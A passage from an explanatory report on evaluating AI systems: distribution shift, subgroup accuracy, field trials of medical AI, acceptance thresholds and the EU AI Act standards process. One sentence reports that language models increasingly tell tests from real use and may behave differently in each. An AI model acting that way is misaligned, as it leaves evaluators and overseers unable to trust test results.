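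Choosing a comparison score is hard because the new images may be more difficult as well as unfamiliar. Farmers in some regions sow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A detector may score worse there because the task is harder, and training it on local photographs might not help. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second detector on a mixture that included images from the new regions, then tested both detectors on the same images from those regions, so the 13.7-point gap is due to the difference in training. The two tissue-slide scores come from different slides, so part of the 22.9-point gap could be due to a difference in difficulty.

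The ten datasets also can't show how often a shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large drops. They list others that they left out because performance held up, including datasets for recognising objects from a car in different places and for judging whether reviews from different years are favourable. A developer who knows only that the data will shift can't tell whether the system will perform worse.

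Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room, and a classifier can use those patterns as clues. To control for this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, collected pictures of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Performance fell by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

A reply, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that many of the pictures show several objects. The researchers gave these cluttered scenes to classifiers built to name one object, when they could have cut out each object first. Some of the drop may therefore come from a change of task. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are long out of date.

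### When familiar data are a good guide

Even if scores fall in new conditions, the system that did better on the old test may still do better in use. The rebuilt ImageNet test in the previous section followed this pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how general this pattern is, using more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks.

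They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after stretching both scales so that a change from 98% to 99% takes more space than one from 50% to 51%. In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as in randomized smoothing. The constants a and b depend on the shift. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar data would get 63% on the new data, one with 90% would get 78%, and one with 95% would get 87%.

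R² measures how closely the models follow the line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Other camera locations | 0.881 |
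| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | Other camera locations | 0.536 |

This is the best evidence that ordinary test scores carry over. It means a developer who improves a model on familiar data can often expect an improvement elsewhere. But using the line to make a forecast requires knowing a and b, and finding them requires labelled data from the new conditions. The fits also include some very weak models, and a line that separates a 50% model from a 95% model may not help much in choosing between models at 95% and 96%.

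The pattern did not hold on the tissue slides from WILDS. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from a new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each design's results over ten training runs. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship.

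Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the straight line can be misleading even where it fits. They searched widely used benchmarks for groups of shifted items on which the models that did best on familiar data did worst, and found some that made up more than half of the shifted test set. An average can conceal this, as an invented example with two chest X-ray models shows.

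| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 92% | 88% |
| Second hospital, 700 ordinary patients | 90% | 80% |
| Second hospital, 300 patients with an enlarged heart | 60% | 70% |
| Second hospital, all patients | 81% | 77% |

Model A is better on average at both hospitals but worse for three patients in ten. Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT account of the research, that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

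That figure comes from a deliberate search for reversals, so it does not show what share of patients a typical change of hospital would affect. Wrong labels could also create some reversals, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The researchers dealt separately with the items that models most often got wrong, which should reduce this problem. They also describe each group as having recognisable common content, which random label errors would not produce.

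*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the straight line to the choice of test data. If a model relies on a misleading clue, the harm will show only in a test where that clue stops working. The paper argues that many popular benchmarks for distribution shift contain no such change. On this view, the regularity that Miller and colleagues measured is real but holds for fairly mild shifts. A hospital would need to know whether its scanners and patients differ from the training data in a way that makes the model's clues stop working, and it can't learn this from the model's score on familiar data.

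### Equal scores, different behaviour

A related problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The training data and the test score do not determine which of these models the developer gets, so something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used to start the training, may decide it.

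Researchers trained the same design repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models had nearly the same test scores but differed more on specialised tests. Models for eye disease differed in how well they handled photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and models for skin conditions differed in how their performance varied across skin types.

A well-known fault in X-ray software shows how two such models could arise. Eriksson and colleagues describe how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs. Most of the positive images also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to find the tube. Its performance dropped by more than 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains.

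One model might detect collapsed lungs by finding the drains used to treat them, while another examines the lung itself. If 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs in a test set have a drain, the first model has 90% recall. The second could also have 90% recall if it misses ten difficult cases. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, the first model would find no collapsed lungs, while the second might still find nine in ten. Their equal recall on the original test gives no reason to prefer either model.

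To find out which of the two explanations is right, an evaluator has to add images on which they predict different answers, in this case collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with drains. More images of the kind already in the test would fit both explanations equally well. Underspecification also means that a test result applies only to one trained model. If a developer retrains the same design on the same data, the new version needs the specialised tests again even if its main score has not changed.

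### Does the average hold for every group?

Two datasets in WILDS show that a model with high average accuracy can do much worse on some kinds of input. In the first, a classifier has to label online comments as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues divided the comments into 16 groups by the demographic identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. The classifier labeled 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Despite its high overall accuracy, a website that used it to remove comments could delete harmless ones from people who mention their own religion or race, or leave up abuse aimed at them.

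Small groups have little effect on average accuracy. If 2% of comments belong to a group with 56% accuracy, raising that group's accuracy to 92% adds only 0.7 percentage points to overall accuracy. A developer who chooses between models by their overall score therefore has almost no incentive to improve results for that group. When Koh and colleagues used a training method that focuses on the group with the lowest accuracy, that group's accuracy rose to 70.0%, still far below the average.

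The vision task was to identify the use of land or buildings in satellite images, such as a school or a shopping centre. One model scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Even if African images are harder to label, that cannot explain the whole difference, because the lowest accuracy in any region rose to 48.6% when the training data included images from the later years used in the test.

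An average score can also hide poor results for groups that aren't demographic. In a dataset of product reviews, a classifier that guessed the star rating averaged 71.9% accuracy over all reviews, but 53.8% or less for a tenth of reviewers. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines the same problem across a benchmark's topics. If a test has hundreds of similar questions on one topic, that topic counts for most of the score. When the researchers removed questions that were too alike, scores changed significantly on unbalanced benchmarks but stayed stable on balanced ones.

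When an evaluator reports results for 16 small groups separately, one will usually look bad by chance, just as the best of 20 similar classifiers looked too good in the previous section. The evaluator should retest that group on new items. The evaluator also has to think of each group beforehand or search for it as Salaudeen and colleagues did. Results for patients with chest drains can be reported only if the data record who has one.

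### Do users and surroundings change the result?

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had shown recall and specificity above 90% before it reached clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics there for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses at these clinics photographed patients' eyes and, before the system arrived, had waited weeks for a specialist to read the images.

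In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many clinics could not darken the room enough for a good photograph. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought readable. Patients without a gradable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey. Slow internet connections delayed results, and queues grew.

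This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as it was in the laboratory. Suppose it accepts 79% of images and finds 90% of the cases in them. If disease is equally common in the rejected images, the classifier directly finds 0.79 × 0.90, or 71%, of all cases. Whether the others are found depends on whether patients make the journey. An evaluator who had removed poor photographs from the test set would have reported 90%.

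A later study of the system in Thailand was more favourable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system had 91.4% recall and 95.4% specificity, while specialists who read the images had 84.8% recall and similar specificity. The system's accuracy carried over well to clinical use, even though the earlier clinics had struggled to fit it into their work.

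With a chatbot, the user supplies the input and interprets the output, so results in use have more ways to differ from the test score. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of ten medical situations. When given the full descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group free to use any other source. Some users left out important details, and others did not adopt a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a benchmark that supplies all the details in one message does not test how well a model gets them from a user.

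A system can also work well in practice when the people deploying it plan for its users. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers credit the tool's fit with the clinicians' routine and an active effort to encourage its use. OpenAI and the clinic company ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result.

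The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that language models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and so may behave differently in each.

### Stating the operating conditions and sampling from them

Developers can make these premises easier to check by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the mole system, these might include adults of all skin types, photographs from recent phones, and daylight or a bright lamp, but exclude moles under nails. Each condition has to be something a user can recognise or the software can measure, so "good lighting" is too vague, as the Thai clinics found.

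Evaluators can then draw test data from the stated conditions. CEN-CENELEC's vision draft recommends representative data, but a representative sample may contain few items from a rare, dangerous condition. Evaluators can instead test the same number of items from each condition and weight the results by how common each condition is. Here is an example for a number-plate reader, with 1,000 plates in each row.

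| Condition | Plates read correctly | Share at site 1 | Share at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daytime | 96% | 60% | 30% |
| Dry, night | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Rain | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted result | | 91.6% | 83.8% |

The plain average of the three rows, 85.3%, is not the right figure for either site. A buyer at a third site can use the table to calculate its own figure, provided that the reader is equally accurate in rain at every site. The table also shows the 70%, which a single score of 91.6% would hide.

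### Field trials

A field trial tests the assumptions that a stored dataset cannot. It can begin with a silent trial, in which the system processes live inputs but nobody acts on its answers. For the mole system, this would reveal unsuitable photographs, unexpected patients and slow connections without putting anyone at risk. Doctors never see the answers in a silent trial, so it wouldn't show whether they trust them too much or ignore them.

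The next stage is supervised use with a comparison group, as in Nairobi. The organisers can then measure both accuracy and outcomes that matter to patients, such as the time to a diagnosis. They should count every patient who arrives, including those whose images the system rejects. A trial still covers only particular places and months, and its staff may receive more training and attention than later users.

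### Monitoring after release

Conditions keep changing after a trial ends. A clinic buys a new camera, a developer updates the model, or users find uses that nobody tested. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. The vision draft's "point-in-time" metrics can be used for this if the measurements are repeated.

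The main obstacle to measuring a system's accuracy in use is finding out the correct answers. When a clinic uses an AI system to check moles for cancer, for example, doctors usually take a tissue sample only from moles that look suspicious. The clinic soon learns which of the system's alarms were false, but it may never learn about the cancers the system missed. It can therefore easily monitor precision (the share of alarms that are correct), but to estimate recall (the share of cancers that the system detects), it has to check some of the moles that the system cleared.

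Estimating recall in use requires checking many of the cases the system cleared. In the worked example from the first section, the system cleared 900 photographs, ten of which showed melanoma. If specialists examined 90 of the 900 at random, they would find one melanoma on average and would have about a 35% chance of finding none. They would find misses faster by checking more of the cases in which the system was least confident, but the clinic would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculated recall.

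While developers wait for confirmed diagnoses, they can monitor other signals, such as image brightness, the share of photographs rejected, the share flagged as melanoma and how often doctors overrule the system. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but these signals do not measure accuracy. A new camera might alter every image without causing an error, and a different mix of patients might raise the number of missed cancers without changing the signals.

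Chance also limits how quickly monitoring can detect a decline. If a clinic sees 50 confirmed melanomas a month and true recall is 80%, the monthly recall estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points. One month at 70% could easily be due to chance. Pooling four months of data halves the standard error, but if recall has fallen to 70%, the system will miss about 20 more melanomas in that time than it would have at 80%.

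## Who decides which tests to run and what score is good enough?

A clinic that finds its system's recall has dropped to 70% still has to decide whether to keep using it. To decide, it needs an acceptance threshold, the minimum score that counts as good enough for a stated use. Metrics don't include this threshold. Under the AI Act, the provider mostly sets it, within limits that standards bodies are still drafting.

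### What an error costs

Suppose two systems screen the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 400 |
| Classification accuracy | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | 150 | 420 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 100 false alarms | 1,050 | 600 |

System A has the higher classification accuracy, but B is better if a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The two break even when a miss does (400 − 50) / (10 − 2), or about 44, times as much harm. A hospital choosing between them therefore only has to decide whether a miss is more or less than about 44 times as bad as a false alarm, not estimate the exact ratio.

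The answer also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, with the same recall and specificity, A would produce 100 misses and about 45 false alarms, and B would produce 20 misses and about 364 false alarms. The break-even ratio falls to about 4 false alarms per miss. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms should therefore use A for general screening and B in the clinic.

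People may also disagree about the ratio because the two errors affect different people. A false alarm takes up hospital staff time, while a miss mainly harms the patient. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observed in 2024 that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the AI Act should address risks to individuals. The Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said one reason was that "risk" has a different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

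An agreed threshold should specify whether it applies to the measured score or to the whole confidence interval. Suppose the hospital requires 90% recall. System A scores exactly 90%, but with only 100 cases of disease, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%. It passes if the rule applies to the measured score and fails if the whole interval has to lie above 90%. System B passes either way. A program that sends all 10,000 people for further tests would also pass, so the rule also needs a limit on false alarms. If the hospital requires 95% recall and at most 100 false alarms, it must reject both A and B.

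### How much should a standard fix?

Article 15 seems to let providers choose which measure to report, so the provider of system A could advertise 99.4% classification accuracy and the provider of B 98% recall. Providers have even more choice with robustness, because they can select which changes to test, how severe to make them and how to summarise the results. Molmo2-8B, the image-and-text model described earlier, lost about 2 points on average and 34 in the worst case. If a standard required only "the drop in performance", the model's developer could report the 2-point average and leave out the worst case.

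Critics of general standards worry that providers can choose easy tests. The argument for general wording is that one passing score cannot suit both a melanoma detector and a crop sprayer, and that the provider usually knows most about how people will use its product. Detailed tests also go out of date, so a standard that named a particular benchmark might be obsolete soon after it took effect. SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the best programming models after about 18 months, while EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about a year just to get from public enquiry to legal effect.

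The European Commission did not set scores in its request to the standards bodies. It asked for specifications with "an appropriate level of detail" and, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and testing methods. The JRC thought that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted them to ensure instead that the provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Under this approach, a provider could still declare 99.4% classification accuracy, but would have to show why that figure is relevant when A misses one sick person in ten.

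Whether this is strict enough depends on the wording. The European Commission will judge the finished standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, according to the Commission's reply. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the same checklist to all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, though the reply doesn't specify whether they were too vague or too detailed.

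### The proposal for layered standards

Tamponi and colleagues argued in November 2025 that general standards alone are not enough for robustness. They called the JRC's wish for standards that are both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition". In their reading, the Commission asked for something more concrete in its original 2023 request. A standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned robustness standards did not do this. Most covered only neural networks and treated them all alike. Providers would have to interpret the rules for themselves, and some might comply only superficially.

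Their proposal keeps the general standards and adds three things:

- **Standards for each domain**, such as healthcare. These would list the changes a system is likely to meet, explain their causes and suggest remedies for each stage of development.
- **A repository of current methods**, which the standards bodies would maintain. It would link tests, metrics and benchmarks to the risks they address and record their limitations. Providers could suggest new methods and share their experience.
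- **Regulatory sandboxes adapted to each sector.** A sandbox is a controlled setting, supervised by a public authority, in which a provider can test a system under realistic conditions.

Specific tests go out of date, but with the repository the standards bodies could replace a benchmark without rewriting the standard. Somebody would have to keep the repository current, though, and Tamponi and colleagues themselves note that a similar OECD catalogue is not up to date. Providers might also propose tests on which their own products do well, so the standards bodies would need to vet each suggestion. The providers' contributions would be only informative, so following them would not bring a presumption of conformity.

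The proposal also means more drafting for committees that are already late. However, work on the framework's robustness part began only in August 2026, nine months after Tamponi and colleagues published their criticism, so its drafters can still take it into account.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, are more optimistic about general standards but arrive at a similar division of labour. They agree that such standards cannot set thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. General standards should define families of tests, and a "profile" for each sector should add the targets. A rail profile and a clinical profile could then use the same tests with different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools. For the mole system, the division might look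 like this:

| Who decides | What they might fix |
|---|---|
| Authors of the general standard | How to measure recall and its uncertainty, which families of robustness test to run, and a duty to set limits before testing |
| Authors of the clinical profile | Minimum recall and specificity at stated rates of melanoma, and well-calibrated confidence for each skin type |
| Provider | The intended users, phones and lighting, and stricter limits where its own risk analysis calls for them |

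For systems that sort patients by urgency, Bisconti and Galisai suggest tying the minimum scores to stated rates of disease, which would deal with the reversal between systems A and B. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they would have the provider release the system to more users in stages and watch for early signs of harm. They also warn that with two layers, the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking a particular requirement.

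Both papers argue about how standards ought to work, but neither tests whether providers choose better thresholds under one arrangement than another. Both recommend general methods with sector-specific detail, so they agree on more than their tone suggests. Timing is the harder problem, because if the general standard gains legal effect years before any clinical profile exists, a provider could receive the presumption of conformity with a threshold it chose itself.

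### Face recognition: a test that the developer doesn't choose

Biometric tests can be more tightly controlled. In the face recognition evaluations described earlier, NIST chooses the photographs, the software interface and the error rate at which it compares systems. A developer therefore cannot pick easier photographs, or make its system look better by accepting more errors of one kind to reduce the other kind. A hospital testing systems A and B this way would adjust both to raise the same number of false alarms, then compare their recall.

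The evaluation gives buyers a public ranking of many algorithms tested in the same way. However, it requires public money and long waits between submissions, and it uses photographs that outsiders cannot check. It covers only the software, so an airport still has to find out how its cameras, lighting and staff affect the results.

NIST sets the test but leaves users to decide what score is good enough. With an error rate of 1 in 93, the Iris ID program would wrongly reject about 108 people a day at a gate used by 10,000 honest travellers. That might be acceptable to an airport with officers standing by but not to the owner of an unstaffed building. NIST now requires newcomers to its one-to-many evaluation to meet a minimum accuracy, but meeting it only qualifies them to enter the test and isn't approval for any use.

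The method suits face recognition because the question is narrow (are these two photographs of the same person?) and the correct answer is usually clear. A public body could run a similar test for melanoma detection if it had enough confirmed cases that developers had never seen. Testing a system that gives legal or medical advice in free text would be much harder, because experts often disagree about which answer is right.

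### Who takes part in the drafting?

Deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer is partly a moral choice, and some of these choices may end up in the standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho made this point when she opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

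The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee, JTC 21, and that the public cannot find out who the committee's experts work for. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

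The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is evidence against a simple industry majority, but outsiders can't easily check it because the results are on the standards bodies' internal platform. Apart from those results, the platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, a connection the complaint wanted them to disclose.

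Nor does a head count measure influence. EU law gives four organisations a special role in representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all four follow the AI work. Their involvement varies a good deal:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management.
- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group.
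- ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads a group that tries to widen participation.
- ECOS, for environmental groups, seems mainly to monitor the work.

The EU helps to pay for this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standardisation work, of which AI is one part. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such organisations to contribute.

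The Commission has seven officials registered as observers on the committee. They advise on the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. The Commission's main power is to refuse to publish a finished standard's reference in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Who can read the drafts?

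Most of the drafting takes place in private. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The European Commission (2025) similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that anyone who wants to see the minutes can register with a national body and ask to take part.

In a statement attached to the European Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC say that, under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on them. Once a draft is ready, all interested parties can comment through the national members during the public enquiry. The two organisations add that they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

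The Commission defended this arrangement by arguing that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying these would exclude companies that provide AI systems and so remove much of the technical expertise.

The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. Two non-profit organisations brought the case that led to the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in favour of disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards whose references the Official Journal has published. On that view, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, and the accuracy and robustness drafts are still outside it. Anjinho was less certain. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning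 how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

Closed drafting can make the tests worse. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use their own definitions of robustness because copyright restricts access to the standards. The people best able to spot a test that is too easy may therefore see it only at the enquiry. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for drafts to be more visible and easier to comment on at that stage. Under the accelerated procedure for some AI standards, even a good comment could be left for the next edition.

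Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), cleared the Commission of maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that the finished standards undergo a meaningful review before approval. But she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

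The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, probably before the accuracy and robustness parts are finished. If the Commission has to issue a new request, it could ask for published minutes or a list of the experts' employers, although CEN and CENELEC can decline.
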